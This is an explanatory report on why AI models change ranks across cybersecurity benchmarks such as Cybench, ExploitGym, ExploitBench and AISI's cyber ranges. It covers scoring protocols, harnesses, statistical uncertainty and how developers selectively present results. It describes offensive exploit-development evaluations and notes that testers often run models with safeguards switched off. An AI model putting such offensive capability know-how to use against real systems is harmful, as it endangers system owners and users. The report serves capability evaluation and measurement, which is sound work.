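# Why AI models change places across cybersecurity benchmarks, and the risk of quoting one chart

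## What cybersecurity benchmarks test and how scores become ranks

A cybersecurity benchmark is a fixed set of security tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. AI developers, government institutes and consulting firms run these tests and usually publish the results as a ranked table or chart. The rankings often disagree, and when two models swap order from one test to another, it is called a rank reversal. A reversal can come from a real difference in skill, the way the tester ran the models, or chance. Telling these causes apart takes some knowledge of what the tasks demand and how a model's attempts are scored.

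### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could use against a system. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen official definitions, some of which cover office procedures and physical controls. Benchmark tasks mostly concern flaws in software.

Suppose a program reserves room for a name of 100 characters and never checks the length of what a user types. The missing check is the vulnerability. A 500-character name that crashes the program is a proof of concept: it shows that the flaw is real. An exploit puts the flaw to work, for example by making the program hand over data that it should keep private. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, here by adding the check. (The NIST's *patching* entry also counts changes that merely add features.)

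Definitions of an exploit vary a little. IEEE's *Exploit* defines the term broadly enough to cover any code or data that uses a vulnerability to cause unintended behaviour, which would include the crashing name. Benchmark designers distinguish a crash from an exploit because the gap between them is large. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes four levels of progress: finding the vulnerability, reproducing it with a proof of concept, exploiting it to run unauthorised code, and reaching an attacker's goal such as stealing data. A model that scores zero at the third level may have managed the first two, or neither.

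Benchmark designers also choose how much to tell the model about the flaw. At the hardest setting, the model sees only the vulnerable code, as an attacker would before anyone had published the flaw. Easier settings add a description, the patch, or a working proof of concept. Two benchmarks could therefore use the same bug and still test different skills.

### Four kinds of test

*PACEbench* (2025), a benchmark of practical attack skills, places existing tests on a scale from question answering to simulated attacks on whole systems. Four kinds of test are relevant to this report.

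Knowledge tests cost the least to run. CyberMetric, for example, has about 10,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as cryptography and network security. According to *CyberCertBench* (2026), language models wrote the questions from textbooks and other technical documents. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran several kinds of tests on models. They found scores of around 70% on security knowledge, but 20–40% in contests where a model must attack its opponents' services while defending its own. They conclude that knowledge does not imply the ability to attack or defend. The percentages alone are weak support for that, because guessing gets some multiple-choice questions right but almost never produces a successful attack. But the general point is hard to dispute, and it is a first reason why models change places across benchmarks.

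A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained security puzzle in which the solver must retrieve a hidden string, the flag. Human hackers have long competed at these. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions and measures difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve each one, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

Other benchmarks use past vulnerabilities from real software. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1,507 of them from 188 projects. The model receives a description of the flaw and the project's code, and must produce a proof of concept that crashes the unpatched version but not the patched one. ExploitGym and ExploitBench instead test whether a model can turn a known bug into an exploit.

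A cyber range is a simulated network where a model must complete a chain of steps to reach a goal. The Last Ones, built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. Models earn credit for how far they get. AISI counts the 32 steps, while *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups them into 9 milestones. Ranges require persistence and planning that single puzzles do not. AISI's ranges are still easier than many real networks because they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

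New tests keep appearing because models outgrow the old ones. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites a warning from Stanford's AI Index that evaluations designed to last for years become saturated within months, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. The benchmarks in use at any given time therefore differ in age and difficulty as well as type.

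### From a task to a place on a chart

Every score belongs to a model together with a protocol, which is everything the tester fixes about the run. Zhang and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scored 17.5% on Cybench. They ran the model in a harness, the software that gives it instructions, tools and memory. The harness let the model issue commands to a Linux machine and kept the opening instructions and the last three exchanges in memory. The model had one attempt at each task, with up to 15 turns and a cap on the text it could take in and produce at each turn. An automatic grader gave 1 if the model found the flag and 0 if it did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the flag in seven of 40 tasks, so its average was 17.5%, the highest of the eight models, and it ranked first. OpenAI's GPT-4o ranked second with five flags.

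Even within that table, the models were not all tested in exactly the same way. OpenAI's o1-preview often returned nothing under the usual cap of 2,000 output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the testers raised its cap to 32,768. The two Claude models among the eight, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, refused some requests on ethical grounds. A refusal scores 0, the same as a failure, so some testers turn off safeguards, the refusals and filters that ordinary users encounter.

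Zhang and colleagues also broke each task into smaller questions, such as which file contains the leaked password, and reran the models with these questions as a guide. In another experiment, they gave the two strongest models three attempts and kept the best one.

| Model | Flags, one attempt | Flags, best of three | Flags with guiding questions, one attempt | Guiding questions answered, one attempt |
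|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | not run | 10.0% | 46.8% |

Each of the three models leads one of the single-attempt columns. With two more attempts, Claude no longer leads GPT-4o. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* page ranks the same eight models by average partial credit, which gives yet another order, with o1-preview second and GPT-4o third.

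The harness matters as much as the scoring rule. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models a terminal session that stayed open between commands, again taking the best of three attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to 20.0% and GPT-4o fell to 10.0%, breaking their tie. Those models are now old, but newer models' scores also depend on the harness. On SWE-bench Pro, a software-engineering benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). Adding one search tool, with everything else unchanged, reversed the order of Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax 2.5. Public leaderboards make this worse by mixing harnesses. As a result, according to *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), a ranking of models also ranks the harness each submitter chose. The same paper cites a harness that scored 19.1% with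 a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

In 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models by how far each could get through an intrusion without supporting software. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, with 13 points against 80 for the leader, Claude Mythos. When the firm added an attack harness, Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) therefore treats the model, its harness and its tools as one system when judging risk. The firm sells defences against autonomous attacks, so it has an interest in alarming results, but it has no obvious interest in undercutting its own ranking.

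Token budgets can also affect rankings, because some models may make better use of a long run than others. AISI found that raising the budget on its cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau.

### One attempt or many

In standard notation, pass@1 is the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts. The two scores can differ greatly. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that an early OpenAI programming model solved 28.8% of their problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred.

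To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues make n attempts at each task, where n is at least k, and count the c that succeed. For that task the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all failures. Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts. Its pass@1 is 30%. For pass@3, there are 35 ways to pick three of the seven failures and 120 ways to pick any three attempts, so the estimate is 1 − 35/120, or about 71%. The tester then averages over all tasks.

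Pass@1 and pass@k can rank models in opposite orders even without noise. Suppose model A always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while model B has a 30% chance of solving each task. A leads on pass@1, 50% to 30%, but with three attempts A stays at 50% and B reaches about 66%. Both orders are valid, but they apply to different situations. Pass@k is suitable when someone can tell which attempt worked, as an attacker often can, because capturing a flag proves success. Pass@1 is more relevant on a closely watched network, where one failure may raise the alarm.

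Evaluators can run a model several times on each task and still report pass@1. AISI ran recent models five times on its capture-the-flag tasks and reported the average success rate, which is a more reliable estimate of pass@1 than a single run gives. If AISI had counted a task as solved when at least one of the five runs succeeded, it would have reported pass@5, and the scores would have been higher.

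### What a rank leaves out

Turning scores into ranks loses the size of the gaps between them. In Booz Allen's index, Claude Mythos came first with 80 points, followed by xAI's Grok-4.5 with 49 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 46. The ranks are evenly spaced, but the first gap is 31 points and the second is 3. Further down, two models tied on 38 and the next two had 37 and 36, so a change of two points could move a model several places.

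A model's rank also depends on which other models were tested. Booz Allen did not test OpenAI's Astra. If it had, and Astra had scored 60, every model below Mythos would have ranked one place lower with the same score.

The other loss is uncertainty. A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the tasks its designers might have chosen, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays for this reason. For a success rate p on n independent tasks, each marked right or wrong,

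standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a score of 50% (p = 0.5), the standard error is √(0.25/40) = 0.079, or 7.9 percentage points, on Cybench's 40 tasks and 1.3 points on CyberGym's 1,507. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly 34% to 66% on Cybench and from 47% to 53% on CyberGym. CyberGym has about 38 times as many tasks, but this reduces the standard error only by a factor of six.

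The gap between two models' scores is uncertain because both scores are uncertain. If the models faced separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the gap would be the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on Cybench, that is about 8 points, more than the 5-point gap between them. Since both models attempted the same tasks, Miller advises using the difference on each task instead, which usually gives a smaller standard error. But even if Claude's seven solved tasks included all five that GPT-4o solved, the standard error would be about 3.5 points and the confidence interval for the gap would still include zero, so the scores don't establish which model is better on Cybench.

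Miller uses two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how this can change the reading of a whole table. Dreadnought wins two of three real benchmarks, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and Galleon wins the third by 2.5. But the data establish only Galleon's lead, because its interval runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points, while the intervals around both of Dreadnought's leads include zero.

Large benchmarks reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test of 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Three is an upper bound because the per-question results were not public, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test, which is less sensitive than a paired one.

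The simple formula can also understate the error. It assumes that tasks are independent, but CyberGym's 1,507 tasks come from only 188 projects. A model that handles one bug in a project may be more likely to handle others in it, which would make the true standard error larger than 1.3 points. Miller found that accounting for such clusters tripled the standard error on one reading test with several questions per passage.

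Task sampling matters only when a claim extends beyond the questions in the benchmark. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's exact questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. For a claim about the exact questions, only the variation between repeated runs matters, and more runs will shrink it. Readers of a chart generally want to know which model is better at this kind of task, and that can remain uncertain even when one model clearly outscores the other on these 40 tasks.

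Standard errors of this kind don't include variation caused by the harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well rankings of the same models on the same tasks agree when only the harness changes. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.852 on one about reproducing research results. The low figure is imprecise, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577, but adding tasks would not make the rankings from different harnesses agree.

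### Counting disagreements between two rankings

Two benchmarks that rank more than two models can agree on the order of some pairs and disagree on others, so it is more exact to compare their rankings pair by pair. A pair that the two benchmarks rank in opposite orders is called a pairwise inversion. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number of inversions, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other.

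Suppose one benchmark ranks three models A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A. Of the three pairs, only B and C keep the same order on both benchmarks. The other two pairs are inversions, because A falls from first to last. Tau is therefore (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3.

With only three models, tau is a coarse measure because it can take just four values (1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1, if there are no ties). Swapping two adjacent models in one ranking changes it by two thirds. With Booz Allen's 18 models, which form 153 pairs, the same swap changes it by about 0.013.

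In a real example from the Cybench results, changing only the scoring rule reverses the order of three models. With guiding questions, GPT-4o ranks first by flags captured, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. By the share of guiding questions answered, o1-preview ranks first, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Every pair is inverted, so tau is −1, although the models, tasks and runs are the same. Tau gives each inversion equal weight, however small the gap, and the flag counts here were seven, six and four out of 40.

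## GPT-5.6 Sol: first, second and third in one summer

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest general-purpose model at the time, on 9 July 2026. In the launch table of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), Sol came third on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench, behind two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In August an aggregator, a website that collects scores from other sources, ranked Sol first on ExploitGym and joint second on CyberGym, two other cybersecurity benchmarks.

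| Test | Sol's score | Sol's place | Ahead of Sol | Where the ranking appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | 33.7% | 1st | no one | aggregator, August |
| CyberGym | 84.5% | joint 2nd | Fugu Cyber, 86.9% | aggregator, August |
| ExploitBench | 73.5% | 3rd | Mythos 5, 78%; Mythos Preview, 74.2% | OpenAI, July |

OpenAI's launch post includes the ExploitGym and ExploitBench scores but not the CyberGym score. CyberGym is also missing from the cybersecurity tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's abilities and risks, so the source for the 84.5% is the aggregator. Sol scored 33.7% with six hours per task and 24.9% with two.

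CyberGym requires a proof of concept and the other two tests require exploits, so some differences in ranking are expected. But much of this pattern comes from which models had scores and how the testers ran them.

### ExploitGym: all or nothing on 898 tasks

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks drawn from known vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser) and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model receives the vulnerable code, a description of the flaw and a proof of concept that triggers it. It must build an exploit that runs code without permission and retrieve a hidden flag as proof, with no credit for partial progress. An AI judge reads the record of the run to check that the exploit used the intended flaw.

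For the main results, the researchers switched off standard defences, such as randomising where a program sits in memory. Each model had one attempt at each task, with a limit of two hours. The models ran with safeguards off, each in a harness suited to that model. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17.5%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13.4%). GPT-5.4 solved 54, and the other four models each solved 15 or fewer.

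The two leaders, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved 91 of the same tasks. Of the tasks that only one of them solved, Mythos Preview solved 66 and GPT-5.5 solved 29. These counts allow the paired comparison that Miller recommends. The gap of 4.1 points has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so Mythos Preview would probably still have led on a different sample of similar tasks.

Mythos Preview's lead was not uniform, though. On the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 solved 22 tasks and Mythos Preview 12. The size of the lead also depended on the scoring rule. If every captured flag had counted, including flags the models reached through some other flaw, the result would have been much closer, at 226 to 210. When the researchers reran the solved tasks with standard defences on, Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21.

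The two models also ran under slightly different conditions. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials itself. Its paper *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. Only one judge, built on a Claude model, checked Mythos Preview's exploits, while two judges checked those of most other models. In an audit, the Claude judge wrongly accepted two of 28 exploits that used an unrelated flaw. At that rate, Mythos Preview would have been wrongly credited with about five tasks, far fewer than its lead of 37.

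### ExploitBench: partial credit on 41 bugs

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, chose a narrower and better defended target: 41 vulnerabilities, all in V8, with its normal defences switched on. The model sees a short description and the patch, but has no proof of concept to start from. Instead of a single pass or fail, there are 16 flags in five tiers:

1. reaching the faulty code;
2. triggering the bug, for example with a crash;
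3. gaining limited control of memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area meant to contain the damage;
4. reading or changing memory outside the sandbox;
5. taking control of the program and running code of the model's choosing.

(Lee and Brumley number the tiers in the opposite direction.) Automatic checks award the flags, without an AI judge.

OpenAI ran each model five times on each bug and counted a flag if any of the five runs captured it. If f is the number of flags captured on a bug, the score is

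score = average of f/16 over the 41 bugs.

The score includes partial credit, so Sol's 73.5% is not the share of bugs it fully exploited. In Lee and Brumley's main runs, Mythos Preview completed an exploit for 18 of the 41 bugs and GPT-5.5 completed none. Yet GPT-5.5 scores 47.9% in OpenAI's table, and almost all of that must be partial credit if the new runs were even roughly similar to the old ones.

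When a benchmark gives partial credit, the order of the models can depend on which level of success is compared. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gained limited control inside the sandbox on 16 bugs, compared with 13 for GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 got outside the sandbox on two bugs, and Gemini did not on any.

The tests also limit effort differently. Lee and Brumley cap each run at 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool. They argue that a time limit penalises models whose provider is slow, and point to a roughly eightfold spread in turns between models on ExploitGym. That spread is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model with the fewest turns, Claude Opus 4.7, often decided that a bug was not exploitable and gave up, after 14 minutes on average. Without it, the spread is about 2.5-fold. A turn cap isn't neutral either, because some models write about three times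 as much per turn as others. For an attacker racing to use a bug before the victim installs a patch, a time limit may be more relevant.

In August, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with extra training for security work. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym but scored below it on ExploitBench at the standard 300 turns. When OpenAI allowed 600 turns, the gap on ExploitBench narrowed. GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length, so the turn cap probably explains part of the reversal in ranking. The rest could be a real difference in skill, since ExploitBench covers only V8 and keeps the defences on.

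### Five flags out of 656

Sol is third on ExploitBench because it scored 0.7 points lower than Mythos Preview. Each of the 41 bugs is worth 2.4 points, so the gap is less than a third of one bug. With 16 flags per bug, the published percentages correspond to 482 of 656 flags for Sol and 487 for Mythos Preview.

OpenAI did not publish results for each bug, so readers can't calculate the standard error of the gap, only estimate it roughly. Suppose the difference between two models' flag counts has a standard deviation of three flags from bug to bug. The standard error of the gap is then (3/16)/√41, or 2.9 points, and a 95% confidence interval extends 5.7 points either way. On that assumption, the data would not establish Mythos Preview's lead over Sol, or even Mythos 5's lead of 4.5 points.

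Changing the test protocol can move a score by more than these gaps. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*, an article from a security vendor, lists several published scores for Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench's public leaderboard, Mythos Preview scored 78% when the harness nudged it to keep going and 72% in another configuration. Anthropic's June launch chart for Mythos 5 put Mythos Preview at 69%. Sol's 73.5% is higher than two of the four available scores for Mythos Preview and lower than the other two.

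Mythos 5's lead over Sol may be more reliable than this suggests. Mythos 5 scores 78% and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 40% in both Anthropic's chart and OpenAI's table. The other two models that appear in both score higher in OpenAI's table, where Mythos Preview has 74.2% instead of 69% and GPT-5.5 has 47.9% instead of 34%. OpenAI most likely copied the two matching scores from Anthropic, although its footnote describes one set-up for all models. If so, Mythos 5 got its 78% under conditions that gave both of the other models lower scores, and it might have scored higher under OpenAI's.

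### The models missing from the ranking

Sol ranked first on ExploitGym, but the aggregator's table had no ExploitGym score for Mythos 5, so Sol was not ranked against it. The ExploitGym and ExploitBench rankings that summer therefore do not show these two models changing places.

Mythos 5 scored 83.8% on CyberGym, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. Sol scored 0.7 points higher, at 84.5%, but trailed Mythos 5 on ExploitBench.

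In June, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier security model, had scored 39.5% on ExploitGym and 85.6% on CyberGym, according to the same Neowin article. Adding that model to the aggregator's rankings would move Sol from first to second on ExploitGym and from joint second to joint third on CyberGym.

That comparison also has a problem, because OpenAI seems to have used different protocols in June and July. GPT-5.5 scored 25.95% on ExploitGym in the June announcement and 15.1% in the July table. Whatever raised GPT-5.5's score in June may also have raised GPT-5.5-Cyber's, and Sol might have scored more than 33.7% under the June conditions.

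The July table also makes Sol's improvement look larger than it was. It puts Sol's result with six hours per task, 33.7%, next to the 15.1% that OpenAI gives as GPT-5.5's best result with two hours. The difference is 18.6 points, but it falls to 9.8 points when both models have two hours, which is still a large gain.

Mythos Preview's ExploitGym cell is blank in OpenAI's table, even though Wang and colleagues had already published its 157 successes in May. At two hours per task, Sol scored 24.9% and Mythos Preview 17.5%, so the table omitted a comparison that favoured OpenAI. The comparison is rough because OpenAI used 869 tasks instead of 898 and ran Sol on an internal service that responds faster than the public one, which helps under a time limit. OpenAI rescaled the times afterwards to match its public service, but some of the rescaled times exceeded the limit.

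### The same model in OpenAI's next table

In September 2026 OpenAI launched a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes Sol again, with different scores. It also lists ExploitGym scores under the names Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Fable is the version of each model that Anthropic offers to the public, and Mythos is the same model with fewer safeguards, available only to vetted organisations. According to a footnote, the ExploitGym scores come from Mythos, so the table below uses that name.

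| Model | ExploitBench, July | ExploitBench, September | ExploitGym, July | ExploitGym, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | not listed | 100% | not listed | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.5% | 78.5% | 33.7% | 30.3% |
| Mythos 5.1 | not listed | blank | not listed | 30.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 78% | blank | blank | 28.4% |
| Mythos Preview | 74.2% | not listed | blank | not listed |
| Claude Opus 5 | not listed | 70% | not listed | 22.0% |

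Sol's ExploitBench score rose by 5 points and its ExploitGym score fell by 3.4. OpenAI has not published a reason for either change. The fall is more surprising, because OpenAI had removed the six-hour limit for the September runs, and extra time should not lower a score.

The most likely cause is new test software. OpenAI stated in footnotes to its August announcement that it had run ExploitGym on a new internal implementation, in isolated environments with strict monitoring, and ExploitBench on an internal implementation. In July it had used the ExploitBench harness. Sol's scores changed when the software did, but OpenAI does not connect the two. A change to Sol seems less likely, since its scores on GPQA Diamond (science questions) and DeepSWE (software engineering) are identical in both tables.

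Chance may also have contributed. If OpenAI ran the same 869 tasks once each time, the difference between two runs would have a standard error of at most about 2.2 points, so chance could produce a fall of 3.4 points. However, the standard error would be that large only if Sol had the same chance of success on every task. Some tasks are nearly always out of reach and others are easy, so the standard error is probably smaller.

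These changes are large compared with the gaps that determine Sol's rank. The rise on ExploitBench is about seven times the July gap between Sol and Mythos Preview. It would also put Sol just above Mythos 5's July score of 78%, moving Sol from third place to first among the July entrants. This doesn't show that Sol has overtaken Mythos 5, because only Sol has a new score.

The September table includes Mythos 5's ExploitGym score, which the aggregator lacked. Mythos 5 scored 28.4%, 1.9 points below Sol, so Sol would have kept its lead over that model on these figures. Mythos 5.1 is ahead of Sol by 0.1 points, or about one task out of 869. Astra is ahead of both Sol and Mythos 5.1 by 12 points.

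### What each company chose to show

The July table has four cybersecurity tests: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, an internal set of capture-the-flag tasks, and SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether models can find bugs in browser engines. The table also includes three Anthropic models, but it has scores for them only on ExploitBench, where Sol came third.

OpenAI would hardly have chosen that comparison if its only aim had been to flatter Sol. A simpler explanation is that it used the scores it could get. Anthropic limited access to Mythos 5, so OpenAI may have depended on scores published by others, and Anthropic had included ExploitBench in its own launch chart. This doesn't explain the blank for Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, although OpenAI may have decided not to use that result because the test set-up was too different.

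OpenAI's September table includes Mythos scores on ExploitGym but leaves them blank on ExploitBench, the reverse of what it did in July. The September ExploitBench row lists Astra at 100%, Sol at 78.5% and Opus 5 at 70%. Sol therefore ranks second on ExploitBench in the September table, but third in the July table.

Both companies made broad claims based on such results. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, it claimed the model had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities in the world. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Sol the state of the art in cyber, and OpenAI's launch post claimed state-of-the-art results in cybersecurity. Yet in the only row of OpenAI's table with scores from another company, two models score higher than Sol. GPT-5.5-Cyber, also from OpenAI, already had a higher announced score than Sol on ExploitGym.

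Narrower versions of Brockman's claim are easier to defend. The models ahead of Sol were available only to vetted users, so Sol may well have been the most capable model on general release. Ordinary users still did not get the tested performance, because OpenAI measured it with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), published two weeks before the launch, more carefully called Sol competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third of the output tokens. A gap of five flags is consistent with that claim.

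### Standings in December 2026

Sol is no longer close to first on ExploitGym. Astra, GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos 5.1 have higher published scores than Sol's September result, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber beats it too. Astra has a perfect score on ExploitBench, so no later model can score higher there.

The newest models are harder to rank. In *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber*, Abdullahi (2026) reported that OpenAI launched the model in early November and restricted it to authorised security researchers. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, but the benchmark table in its *Claude Mythos 5.2* omits ExploitGym, ExploitBench and CyberGym. The table's two cybersecurity tests are CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios from the security lab Irregular, and CVE Rediscovery, which has scores only for Anthropic's models.

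| Model | CyScenarioBench | CVE Rediscovery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 76.3% | 89.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, without safeguards | 67.6% | 81.3% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 61.7% | 78.3% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 61% | blank |

Mythos 5.2 scores 15 points higher than GPT-6 Cyber on CyScenarioBench, but according to a footnote, each company's scores come from different tasks. The gap could reflect easier tasks as well as a better model, and the table gives no way to separate the two. Mythos 5.2 also leads Anthropic's other models on both tests, which is a more informative comparison.

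Sol's July result on CyScenarioBench also depends on how successes are counted. In Irregular's tests, it solved seven of 11 challenges (64%) but succeeded in only 28% of attempts on average. OpenAI's models appear to have made no progress since July if GPT-6 Cyber's 61% is compared with the 64%, but to have more than doubled their success rate if it is compared with the 28%. The tasks may have changed as well, so neither comparison is reliable.

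Neither OpenAI's September table nor Anthropic's current one includes GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. Anthropic compares Mythos 5.2 with GPT-6 Cyber on cybersecurity and with the original GPT-6 Astra on most other subjects. The two tables have no cybersecurity test in common, so a reader cannot combine them to rank GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Cyber and Mythos 5.2.

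## GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview in the UK institute's tests

AISI runs its own tests on models from several developers, so no company tests its own model or chooses which rivals to show. Even so, in spring 2026 the two strongest models ranked in opposite orders on AISI's two kinds of test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored higher on expert-level security puzzles, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview more often completed a simulated attack on a company network. Both leads were tiny, and AISI soon tested a newer version of Mythos Preview that did better.

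### Separate puzzles and one long attack

AISI calls the puzzles narrow tasks. It had 95 of them that spring, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, on subjects such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts the tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need. The easiest level suits a technical novice such as a data analyst, and the hardest typically requires at least ten years of experience in the field. On the two upper levels, AISI gave a model five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

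The Last Ones, the 32-step range, tests whether a model can combine such skills. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes it as a network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts without login details and must reach a protected database. The leading models had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* explains that in runs that long, the harness condenses the earlier part of the record so that the model can continue.

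The steps form a chain, so a model that cannot get past step 12 will usually get no credit for the 20 steps after it, even if it could have done them. Thirty-two steps therefore give much less information than 32 separate puzzles would. The same problem affected AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Neither GPT-5.5 nor the first version of Mythos Preview completed it. Both got stuck in ordinary IT systems before they reached the industrial controls, so their failures are not evidence about their skill with those controls.

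### The spring reversal

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview, first version |
|---|---|---|
| Expert tasks, average success | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| The Last Ones, full completions | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, average steps completed | about 22 | about 22 |

The Decoder reports that the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview on expert tasks is within the margin of error, which the small size of the test explains. AISI gave each model five attempts per task. The two models' scores, along with those of GPT-5.4 (52.4%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (48.6%), are consistent with 21 expert tasks, or 105 attempts per model. That would mean GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times.

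Repeating a task five times reveals little about how a model would do on other tasks, so the standard error depends mainly on the number of tasks, which is 21. For GPT-5.5 it could be as high as √(0.714 × 0.286/21), or 9.9 points, and for Mythos Preview slightly more. Comparing the models task by task would give a smaller standard error for the gap, but a lead of three attempts would still be very weak evidence of a real difference between them.

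The order on expert tasks also depends on which AISI report a reader uses. AISI's first report on Mythos Preview, in April, gave the model's success rate on these tasks as 73%. By that figure, Mythos Preview is ahead of GPT-5.5, at 71.4%, and leads on both tests, so the models don't change places. The later report puts Mythos Preview's rate 4.4 points lower, a drop larger than GPT-5.5's lead in that report. AISI may have changed the set of tasks between the two reports or repeated the runs, and either would be normal practice.

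Which model leads on the range depends on the scoring rule. Mythos Preview completed the full range one more time than GPT-5.5, but the two models completed roughly the same number of steps on average. Both averaged well above Claude Opus 4.6's 16 steps.

### What ten runs can show

Fisher's exact test suits small counts like these. It assumes that the two models are equally good and holds the total number of successes fixed. It then calculates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would split the successes at least as unevenly as in the data. Researchers conventionally take a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference.

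Mythos Preview completed the range three times and GPT-5.5 twice, in 20 runs combined. Five completions cannot be split more evenly than that, so the p-value is exactly 1.0. The completion counts therefore provide no evidence that Mythos Preview was better.

These results also don't show that the models were equal. After three successes in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for a model's true completion rate runs from about 7% to 65%. After two, it runs from about 3% to 56%. Either model's true rate could therefore be much higher than the other's.

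Someone who sees only the ranking will almost always see a leader, though. Suppose two identical models each have a 30% chance of completing the range on any run. The probability that they tie after ten runs each is

P(tie) = Σ [C(10, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(10−k)]², summed over k from 0 to 10,

which is about 0.19. In the other 81% of comparisons, one of the two identical models "wins". In about 22%, it wins by three completions or more.

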